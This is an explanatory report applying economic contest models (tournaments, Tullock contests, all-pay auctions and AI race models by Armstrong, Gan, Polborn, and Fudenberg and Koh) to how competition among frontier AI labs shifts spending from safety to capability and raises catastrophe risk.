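# How competition for first place among AI labs affects spending on safety

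## Contests, prizes and the choice between capability and safety

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each lab divides its money, staff and computing power among several uses, including capability research, which makes models more capable, and safety work, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm. People who work on AI governance have long worried that the labs' competition for first place shifts resources from safety to capability.

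Since the 1960s, economists have studied contests, which are competitions where each participant spends their own money or effort and the reward depends on how they do relative to others. Lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and election campaigns fit this description, and the rivalry among AI labs roughly does too.

### What the labs compete for

A lab's rank prize is the money, market share, staff or prestige it gains by finishing higher. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. In November, in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before fees. Only part of such money is a rank prize, since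 a lab in third place has customers and investors too. But position matters for raising it. Anthropic filed to list its shares in June 2026, ahead of OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026), the first company to list would have an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent.

The labs spend much of the money they raise on computing power. *Leading AI companies*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported a further $895.4 billion of commitments.

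A lab can use its chips for any purpose, so capability and safety research compete for them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, with shares that add up to one. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI also found that final training runs use only a small part of the research computing power at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. It explained that companies at the frontier must spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work. A safety team that wants to run an experiment therefore needs chips that a capability team could use for its own experiments that week.

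*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition also gives a lab reason to put most of its labor, both human and AI, into capabilities. Many in the field call what a lab gives up for safety the "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defines as the computing power and time that safety protocols take away from development.

Labs do not always have to chobetween capability and safety spending. A lab whose computing budget is growing several-fold a year can increase both at once, and it can free up chips for capability research by serving fewer customers instead of cutting safety. Some safety work also brings in revenue. Outsiders cannot easily see how labs divide their spending between the two. A commenter in *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that frontier labs rarely publish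 work that improves their best models, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. Counting papers would therefore overstate the share of their budgets that labs spend on safety.

The labs describe their business as a contest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, highlights a claim in the company's October filing that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build its own successors. A company that believes this will struggle to treat capability research as just another budget item. The difficulty depends on how much the prize is worth and how much an extra dollar improves the chance of winning it, both of which the basic contest models quantify.

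### Lazear and Rosen's tournament

A vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, without a matching increase in skill. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained the raise as a prize that motivates all the junior executives who hope to win it to work harder.

Their model has two contestants. Each one's output is effort plus luck, and the higher output wins. The rules fix the winner's prize, W₁, and the loser's prize, W₂, in advance, which makes the contest a tournament. The difference W₁ − W₂, called the prize gap, is all that a contestant gains by winning rather than losing.

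Now suppose both contestants are working equally hard, and one considers doing slightly more. The extra effort changes the result only if luck would otherwise have left the two almost level. The probability density of the difference in their luck at zero, written g(0), measures how likely such a near-tie is. Multiplying it by the prize gap gives the value of a little more effort, and each contestant keeps going until the marginal cost of effort, C′(e), has risen to meet it:

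C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

If luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π).

An example with invented figures illustrates the equation. Two labs compete for a first prize of $15 billion and a second prize of $5 billion. They measure effort in months of progress, and luck has a standard deviation of 2.8 months, so g(0) is about 0.10 per month. One more month of progress therefore raises a lab's chance of winning by about ten percentage points, which is worth $1 billion given the $10 billion prize gap. If e months of progress cost e²/10 billion dollars, the marginal cost is e/5 billion dollars a month. Each lab then stops at five months and spends $2.5 billion, but its chance of winning is still one half.

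If the first prize rises to $20 billion, the gap becomes $15 billion, effort rises to 7.5 months and each lab spends about $5.6 billion. Adding $5 billion to both prizes would leave the gap, effort and spending per lab unchanged, though it might change the number of firms willing to enter.

Less luck also means more effort, up to a point. Halving the standard deviation in the original case doubles g(0), and under the equation each lab then makes ten months of progress at a cost of $10 billion. But an even chance at the extra $10 billion for first place is worth only $5 billion, so either lab would do better to give up and take second prize. The equation no longer describes a stable outcome. Lazear and Rosen noted that their solution exists only where chance plays a significant part.

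### Tullock's contest and the all-pay auction

In Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, so a lab that accounts for 30% of all spending has a 30% chance of winning. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that the same formula can describe a prize that contestants divide, such as a market in which each firm's share of sales equals its share of spending.

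In a contest for a prize worth V, one player spends x and all the others together spend Y. The player's expected gain is V·x/(x + Y) − x. The player gains by spending more until the last dollar adds one dollar of expected winnings, which happens when V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all N players are alike, Y equals (N − 1)x, and each spends V(N − 1)/N². Total spending is therefore (N − 1)/N of the prize.

Two players together spend 50% of the prize's value, and five spend 80%. Each player's spending falls from 25% of the prize with two players to 16% with five, because each new rival makes winning less likely for everyone. Total spending still rises because the newcomer spends more than the others cut. After costs, each of five players can expect to keep just 4% of the prize. Corchón observes that equal contestants would all be better off without the contest, since each spends only to keep the chance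 it would have had anyway.

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays what they bid, and the highest bidder is certain to win. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out how rational players behave. No predictable level of spending is stable. If one firm is sure to spend $4 billion, its rival can win by spending a dollar more. The first firm then has reason to top that, and once the bids approach the value of the prize, the firm that expects to lose prefers to spend nothing. So the players randomise. Two equal firms competing for $10 billion each pick a sum between zero and $10 billion, with every sum equally likely. Each spends $5 billion on average, though in a particular race they might spend $2 billion or $18 billion between them. Expected total spending equals the prize and expected profit is zero, and Baye and colleagues proved that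 both results hold for any number of equal players.

Firms spend less in total when the race is lopsided. Suppose winning is worth $10 billion to one firm and $6 billion to a second, perhaps because the second is less efficient at turning money into results. In equilibrium, the weaker firm spends nothing 40% of the time, and expected total spending drops to $4.8 billion.

### Contest sensitivity and winner-take-all

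These models differ mainly in contest sensitivity, or how strongly a given lead raises the chance of winning the prize. Tullock's formula represents it by raising each player's effort to a power, ε. At ε = 0, effort makes no difference and the contest is a lottery. At ε = 1, each player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as above. For equal players and values of ε up to 1, total spending is ε(N − 1)/N of the prize. Tullock's contest becomes the all-pay auction as ε grows without limit, and Lazear and Rosen's tournament does the same as luck disappears.

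Expected total spending by equal players, as a share of the prize:

| Contest | Two players | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (ε = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tullock, ε = ½ | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| Tullock, ε = 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| All-pay auction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For AI labs, Gan measures the lead in months. In the main calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. Gan set the sensitivity of the odds to a lead at the level that makes the labs in the model put half of their computing power into capability research, so these figures are not measurements of the AI market.

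The term "winner-take-all", often applied to such races, describes how the prize is divided. In a winner-take-all contest, first place receives everything. If every rank receives the same, the prize gap is zero and nobody has a reason to compete for position. The Olympics lie in between, with medals for three and some publicity for the rest. A lottery with a single jackpot is also winner-take-all, but no amount of training helps anyone to win it. A strong incentive to get ahead therefore needs both a wide prize gap and a contest whose outcome is sensitive to effort, though more of one can make up for less of the other. In the two-lab case above, a gap of $20 billion with twice as much luck would produce the same five months of effort as a gap of $10 billion. In Gan's model, too, the incentive depends on sensitivity multiplied by the share of the industry's value that is distributed by rank,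 which Gan assumes to be half.

### Prizes by rank and pay by output

A lab paid by output would earn a set amount for each unit of capability it delivered, whatever its rivals did. Under a prize for rank, a lab earns as much for winning by a week as for winning by a year, and nothing for an improvement that leaves the order unchanged. A rival's progress also lowers every other lab's expected reward.

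Lazear and Rosen showed that rank prizes are not inherently wasteful. If workers are indifferent to risk and the gap between prizes is the right size, pay by rank produces the same efficient effort as pay by output. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* found that for workers who dislike risk, the better scheme depends on shocks that hit all contestants alike, as a chip shortage might hit all labs. The best tournament does better than the best individual contracts when such shocks are large, because ranking filters them out, but the individual contracts do better when there are none.

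Employers set the size of the gap for junior executives, but no one sets it for AI labs. In the two-lab case, a gap of $10 billion produces the right effort if a month of progress is worth $1 billion to society, and too much if it is worth less. Lazear and Rosen relied on employers to find the right figure, because a firm that sets its gap too wide drives its workers to invest too much, and a competitor can hire them away by offering a narrower one. In AI, some customers pay for a model that is good enough for their task, which is close to paying by output. Others switch to whichever model leads, and investors and recruits have their own reasons to favor a leader. The resulting gap may be far wider than the value of faster progress would justify, or it may be narrower.

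### Too much by which standard

A claim that labs overinvest in capability compares their spending with one of two benchmarks. The joint benchmark is what the labs would choose if they decided together, for example by agreeing to a common rule that limits every lab equally. One of them will win the prize whatever pace they all keep, so labs deciding together have no reason to hurry for it. The social benchmark is what would be best for everyone, including customers and bystanders. Gan uses the joint benchmark and states that it leaves out the benefits customers enjoy beyond what they pay and losses to people outside the labs.

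The labs' joint interest and society's interest can conflict. Suppose two labs compete in Tullock's contest for a $10 billion prize. Together they spend $5 billion on capability research, though they would jointly prefer to spend nothing. If the research also gives customers $8 billion of benefits that they do not pay for, society is $3 billion better off with the contest than without it. Corchón makes a similar distinction, arguing that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might well subsidise a contest in research and development. If the labs' research also causes an expected $6 billion of damage to people who are neither customers nor shareholders, the $3 billion gain becomes a $3 billion loss. Evidence that labs go faster than they would jointly choose therefore does not show whether society would want them slower. That depends on the size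 of the benefits and dangers that the labs do not take into account.

Labs can do too much capability research without cutting their safety budgets. In Gan's model, every lab keeps 5% of its computing power for safety however hard it races, and gets the extra computing power for research by using less to serve customers. Racing is still more dangerous in the main calibration, because safety researchers have fewer months to learn before AI systems become more capable.

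There are three main views on how this applies to real labs. Some people think the rewards of first place lead labs to spend too much on capability research and too little on safety. Others expect shared danger to restrain the labs, since a catastrophe at one would ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines that possibility with a model in which firms' research creates a common risk of disaster. A third group argues that a careful lab should try to finish first, because leading brings the money, staff and influence that safety work needs.

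## The case that competing for first place leaves safety underfunded

The argument that competition leaves safety underfunded applies even if everyone in charge of a lab fears a catastrophe. A lab that slows down to work on safety falls behind its rivals and bears that loss alone, while the extra safety protects the rivals too. Each lab therefore slows down less than it would if the labs decided together.

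### A worked example

The following illustrative model was devised for this report, and its figures do not describe real labs. N labs have equal budgets, and each spends a share x on capability and the rest on safety. A lab's chance of winning equals its share of total capability spending, as in Tullock's contest. The chance that the industry survives equals the average safety share, so if every lab spends 40% on safety, the chance of survival is 40%. A catastrophe leaves every lab with nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets a share v of the industry's value, and the labs divide the rest equally.

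In this example, capability only affects which lab wins and has no social value, so labs deciding together would spend as little on it as they could.

Suppose three labs compete for an industry worth $300 billion, the winner takes all of it (v = 1), and each lab spends half its budget on capability. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning and a one-in-two chance of surviving, so its expected value is $50 billion. If one lab moves one percentage point of its budget from safety to capability, its chance of winning rises to 33.8%, and everyone's chance of survival falls to 49.7%. That lab's expected value rises by about $320 million, even though the three labs' combined expected value falls by $1 billion, because each rival's falls by about $660 million.

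Its rivals face the same temptation, so capability spending climbs until a further increase no longer pays. If one lab spends a share xᵢ and all the shares add up to X, that lab's expected part of the industry's value is

(1 − X/N) × (v·xᵢ/X + (1 − v)/N)

When every lab spends the same share x, each can expect 1/N of whatever survives. Raising xᵢ slightly lowers survival at a rate of 1/N, which costs the lab 1/N². It also raises the lab's chance of winning at a rate of (N − 1)/(N²x), which is worth v(1 − x)(N − 1)/(N²x). Spending settles where the cost equals the gain:

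x = (N − 1)v(1 − x), and therefore x = (N − 1)v / (1 + (N − 1)v)

The share of each budget that goes to capability, which in this example is also the chance of catastrophe:

| Share of value awarded by rank | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 (winner-take-all) | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| v = 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| v = 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 29% |

Three labs in a winner-take-all contest accept a two-in-three chance of catastrophe to compete for a prize they can't make any larger. Even when rank decides only a tenth of the value, they spend a sixth of their money on the contest.

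Labs underfund safety partly because each one counts only its own loss when it makes everyone less safe. Gan calls the damage that falls on others the hazard externality. With three equal labs, this is two-thirds of the total.

The example is harsher than the real market in some ways. Real capability is useful, so even labs acting together would spend some money on it. Real labs can also pay for research in other ways, whereas in the example every dollar spent on capability comes out of safety.

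### What rivals know about each other

The labs in the example are identical, and who wins depends heavily on luck. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in ability, and luck does not affect which team wins.

Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

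A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number μ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. That point rarely changes the order of the teams if μ is 10, but it outweighs any difference in ability if μ is 0.1. As μ approaches zero, the teams take no precautions.

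Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it also faces extra danger in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

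A team's choice of safety level depends on what it knows about its rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut precautions the most because the added danger matters only if they win, which is unlikely. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3. At that level, the enemy can only tie, even if it drops every precaution.

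With μ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = ½ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because some teams learn from it that they would gain by cutting safety. If teams know only their own capability, a reckless team wins only when all its rivals are weak too, which is rare when capability counts for a lot (large μ). If capabilities are public, two strong teams that find themselves nearly level will both cut safety, and close races are more common than races in which everyone is weak. When capability counts for little and enmity is low, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Adding teams generally increases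 the danger, but if teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot, a larger field can be safer because its winner is less likely to be weak. The journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), makes its practical advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) tests one such change by adding luck to a race between two states. A better score raises a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. The race is still at least as safe when neither state knows any capabilities as when each knows only its own. Letting both states know each other's capabilities is more dangerous than letting each know only its own, but only when a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. When luck matters more, a state that is nearly level gains less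 by cutting safety, and a state that learns it is far behind competes less.

In the plotted case, public knowledge of capabilities becomes the more dangerous of the two at a sensitivity of 6. At that level, dropping all precautions multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 400. In Gan's setting for AI labs, a lab would need a lead of almost seven years to raise its odds that much. If that setting is even roughly right, the danger of labs knowing each other's capabilities is a weak part of the case against competition.

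Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, when the United States was close behind, and the US government quickly prioritized its own delayed satellite project. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 without setting off a race among its rivals. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they are poor tests of it.

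Another of their extensions matters more for AI. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but several labs train and run powerful models at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the danger as well. If two bitter enemies do not know their capabilities, are already cutting corners, and contribute equally to the danger, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster. Each one's precautions still lower its chance of winning, but now have only half the protective effect.

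### Racing when the goal is not worth reaching

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. They found that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

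Dziuda explained the reason to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In an invented example, a safe victory is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe would cost it $200 billion, and whoever reaches AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. A firm that is sure to win can expect to lose $20 billion. If it stays out and a rival wins, it can expect to lose $80 billion. The firm would be best off if nobody reached AGI, but if somebody is going to, it is much better off winning.

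*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a similar conclusion about when to launch. Under standard investment theory, a company should delay when a mistake would be costly and hard to reverse. But the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable, and the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the choice between launching and waiting because each competitor faces it either way.

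It drops out only to the extent that the danger would exist without the extra competitor. Suppose the firm above has an even chance of winning if it enters, and its entry makes everyone hurry, raising the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 50%. It can then expect to lose $75 billion by entering, less than the $80 billion it can expect to lose by staying out. If its entry raised the risk to 55%, it would expect to lose $87.5 billion and would do better to stay out. Whether a company can defend racing by saying that others will race anyway therefore depends on how much danger its own participation adds.

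Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If the number of firms is below a critical level, they spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives. Above that level, the extra resources make it more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, the model also helps explain why some executives call for stricter regulation while investing billions in development, since a rule that also bound their rivals would relieve the pressure on them.

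Competition can also lead companies to test a system less before releasing it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci modelled two firms that can either release a system now or test it first. An untested release loses money on average, after counting the firm's liability for harm. If tests are perfectly accurate, firms deciding together would test first, because they could learn everything an early release would teach them more safely. But if they decide separately, both may release immediately, because the first to market keeps a larger share of it.

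The temptation grows if the two systems are likely to be both safe or both unsafe. A head start is worth most when the rival's system is also safe, since an unsafe one would not be competing for customers.

Choi and colleagues also found that if tests are inaccurate and the systems share the same flaws, each firm may wait too long for the other to release first so that it can learn from what happens. A first-mover advantage is therefore not enough to cause premature release. In the model, firms can also withdraw a system once it proves unsafe, so the results apply better to ordinary product failures than to an irreversible loss of control.

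### Why a careful lab may copy a reckless one

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes conditions under which labs that care more about safety would not be more careful, which would make competition more worrying. In the paper, each lab decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps the lab win, but a catastrophe follows if any lab loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance.

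In this model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the lab with the loosest restrictions. A stricter lab can loosen its own to match and improve its chance of winning without making a catastrophe more likely. Any lab that places some value on winning will therefore do this, however much it fears a catastrophe. All the labs end up with the same restrictions, at a level that depends on the lab that values winning most, because that lab has the strongest incentive to loosen them further.

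Polborn worked out the result for the case where the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the restrictions. If π is the value of winning to the most reckless lab, measured against a loss of 1 in a catastrophe, and α is the contest sensitivity, the chance of catastrophe is

1 / (1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ))

Suppose π is 0.1, so that even the most reckless lab cares ten times as much about avoiding a catastrophe as about winning. With two labs and an α of 3, the chance of catastrophe is 7%. With an α of 30, which makes a small advantage almost decisive, it is 42%. These figures are for the safest stable outcome. Another stable outcome, in which no lab keeps any restrictions, always exists because a lab gains nothing by keeping its own once its rivals have dropped all of theirs.

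The result depends on the assumption that catching up with the least cautious lab adds no danger. If each lab's models could cause a catastrophe on their own, a careful lab would reduce the total risk by holding back, and it might well choose to. Polborn also notes that if greater capability costs money to develop, labs that care much less about winning may stop at a lower level than the most eager ones. The model fits best where labs are deciding whether to drop a precaution that a rival has already dropped, and where the same hidden limit applies to everyone's technology.

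Polborn's answer on the number of competitors differs from that of the later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In Polborn's model, two labs are more dangerous than one or than any larger number. With an α of 30, the chance of catastrophe falls from 42% with two labs to 32% with five and 21% with ten. The risk falls because a slight edge is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, while each lab would still lose its own future in a catastrophe. In the worked example, by contrast, each lab's contribution to the danger shrinks as the field grows, so each has less reason to hold back. Whether two labs are safer than five depends on whether the danger comes from the least careful lab or builds up across all of them.

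### The price of one more month

These models show why labs might race but give little indication of how fast. Gan accounted for time by asking how much a one-month delay would have to improve everyone's safety for a lab to accept it.

The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, and more research shortens the period. The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of about 11%.

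A delay lowers this total by giving safety researchers longer to learn, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but raises it by leaving the labs running dangerous systems for longer. At the racing pace in Gan's main calibration, an extra month of learning removes about 0.108 from the cumulative hazard, and the extra exposure adds back about 0.026. The net saving is roughly 8% a month. Gan calls this saving V, the value of a month. If safety researchers learned nothing as time passed, V would be negative, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would want to slow down.

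Suppose three labs are tied and one speeds up enough to finish a month earlier. If all three did so, they would add V to the cumulative hazard. One lab alone adds V/3, since each accounts for a third of the danger.

In return, the lab gets its money a month sooner, which is worth 0.25% of its stake at Gan's discount rate, r. It also improves its odds of winning the rank prize. Gan's contest sensitivity, κ, is 0.075 per month, so a month's lead raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. Rank decides half of the industry's value (π = 0.5), which makes those extra points worth 2.5% of everything the lab can expect to own. The total gain is 2.75%, so the lab stops speeding up only when V/3 reaches 2.75%, or V reaches about 8.3%. For any number of labs:

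V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, and therefore V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side of the second equation the racing hurdle. A racing lab turns down a month's delay unless the delay would cut the cumulative hazard by at least this amount.

Under a common rule all the labs finish together, so none gains on the others, and labs choosing the rule count all of the danger. A month's delay then only means getting the money a month later, so the hurdle is r, or 0.25% a month. Of the 8.3% that racing labs require, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. If the labs have a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe, racing labs would accept a month's delay for everyone only if it raised that chance to at least about 27%, while labs under a common rule would accept a rise of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

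Gan's main results for three labs are:

| How the labs choose their speed | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Progress continues despite the tiny research shares because computing power in the model doubles every six months whatever the labs do. The small shares also reflect the model's low penalty for delay. If better AI arrives four years later, the only loss comes from discounting at 3% a year. A common rule that also counted medical advances or other public benefits would probably allow more research than Gan's.

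In this model, adding labs raises the hurdle from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Research takes 11% of computing power with two labs, 50% with three and 95% with four, which is the most the model allows. For these figures, Gan assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the total danger at a given research share. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs can respond by doing less research, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

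### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, and a common rule lowers it by 69. The contest therefore seems to account for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

The contest explains much less of the gap if the hazard externality is removed first. Gan also calculated what happens when labs still compete for the prize but each counts all of the danger that its own research adds. The labs then put 3.1% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. The contest explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaging this with the earlier figure gives 65%.

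The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same reward, so the hazard externality magnifies the effect of the contest. In the worked example, with three labs and a winner-take-all prize, capability spending is 67%. It falls to zero if rank stops mattering, so the contest appears to account for the whole problem. If each lab instead counts the damage to all three, spending falls to 40%, and the contest appears to account for only 60% of the problem. Neither figure is the contest's true share, because the two effects can't be separated.

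The contest also explains less if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| Share of the gap that the contest explains | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

When the contest is removed first, its share drops to 35% if the risk at full speed is 15%, and to zero if the risk is about 12%. At that lower risk, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make labs put half of their computing power into research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed, which should be more dangerous. Someone who thinks the danger is small even at full speed can accept the whole model and still conclude that the prize for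 first place contributes little to the underfunding of safety.

Gan fitted the contest sensitivity to an assumed racing pace, so none of these percentages estimates how real labs behave. At that pace a month's delay is worth 8.3%, but discounting and the hazard externality justify a hurdle of only 0.75%. The contest had to supply the difference, so its large part in the racing hurdle follows from the assumed pace. The calculation does show that if labs face a 75% risk and race this fast, discounting and the hazard externality alone cannot explain their pace.

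The results also depend on the assumption that rank decides half of the industry's value. If rank decides only a quarter of it and the sensitivity stays the same, the chance of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 49%. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, half of computing power is not the stable choice at any contest sensitivity.

The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the number of companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of August 2026 policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

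The model is also a better guide to speed than to safety budgets, because Gan fixed the safety share and left customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. If the labs in the model could choose their safety share, they would move chips from customers to safety researchers, because doing so would not lower their payoffs.

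## The case that shared danger restrains the labs

A lab that causes a catastrophe loses its own business along with everyone else's, so even a lab that cares only about profit has a reason to be careful. In most of the models above, that reason is too weak to stop a race. But each lab in those models chooses once and takes its rivals' choices as given. Real labs see some of what their rivals do, so a lab can slow down, wait to see whether others follow, and speed up again if they don't.

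In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh asked when shared danger is enough to make two profit-maximizing firms slow down without government help.

### A race in which firms can respond

In the model, each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing at full speed). Its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one.

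There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and usually becomes more likely the further the firm is above the threshold. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

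Now put the two firms level with each other, exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which means holding their speed to g so that safety keeps up, or they can race. Racing adds 1 − g more capability a year than pacing does, in exchange for a hazard. The arithmetic is simplest if that hazard is a constant, λ. (Fudenberg and Koh convert a hazard that rises with distance into an equivalent constant one.) If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm speeds up and its rival's progress stays the same, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. These two figures divide the possibilities into three regions:

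- **Only racing.** If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), a firm does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will pace.
- **Racing and pacing both possible.** If λ lies between the two figures, both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Only pacing survives.** If λ is above (1 − g)α, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Racing in all circumstances is then no longer a stable strategy.

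In an invented example, a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30% and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%. The hazards that separate the regions are then:

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Both possible | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of full speed | Below 5% a year | 5% to 15% | Above 15% |
| Four-fifths of full speed | Below 2% a year | 2% to 6% | Above 6% |

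Faster safety progress favors pacing because a firm then gains less by racing. A higher hazard also favors pacing. If the hazard rises with distance, patience does too, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that come late in a race. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain stable even if safety advances at almost full speed.

The model has no separate prize for rank, since profits change smoothly with capability. A rank prize that only moves customers from one firm to the other would add roughly the same amount to α and β. If it adds 20 percentage points to each in the first row of the example, the lower boundary stays at 5% and the upper one rises from 15% to 25%. Pacing remains possible at the same hazards as before, but the firms can now get stuck in a race at hazards that would otherwise have ended it.

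In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the rival will never slow down, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up earns 1.5% less than it would by racing on. If the rival will start pacing once the two are level, the leader earns more by slowing down. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms race even when both would have paced from a safer starting point, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

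The firms hold back to protect their profits, and they may hold back much less than the public would want. Those in the example's first row race when the hazard is 4% a year, which amounts to a one-in-three chance of disaster over a decade. The model also doesn't cover the effect of safety budgets, because its threshold advances at the same speed whatever the firms spend.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

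Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a lag, during which a firm's new capability is invisible to its rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

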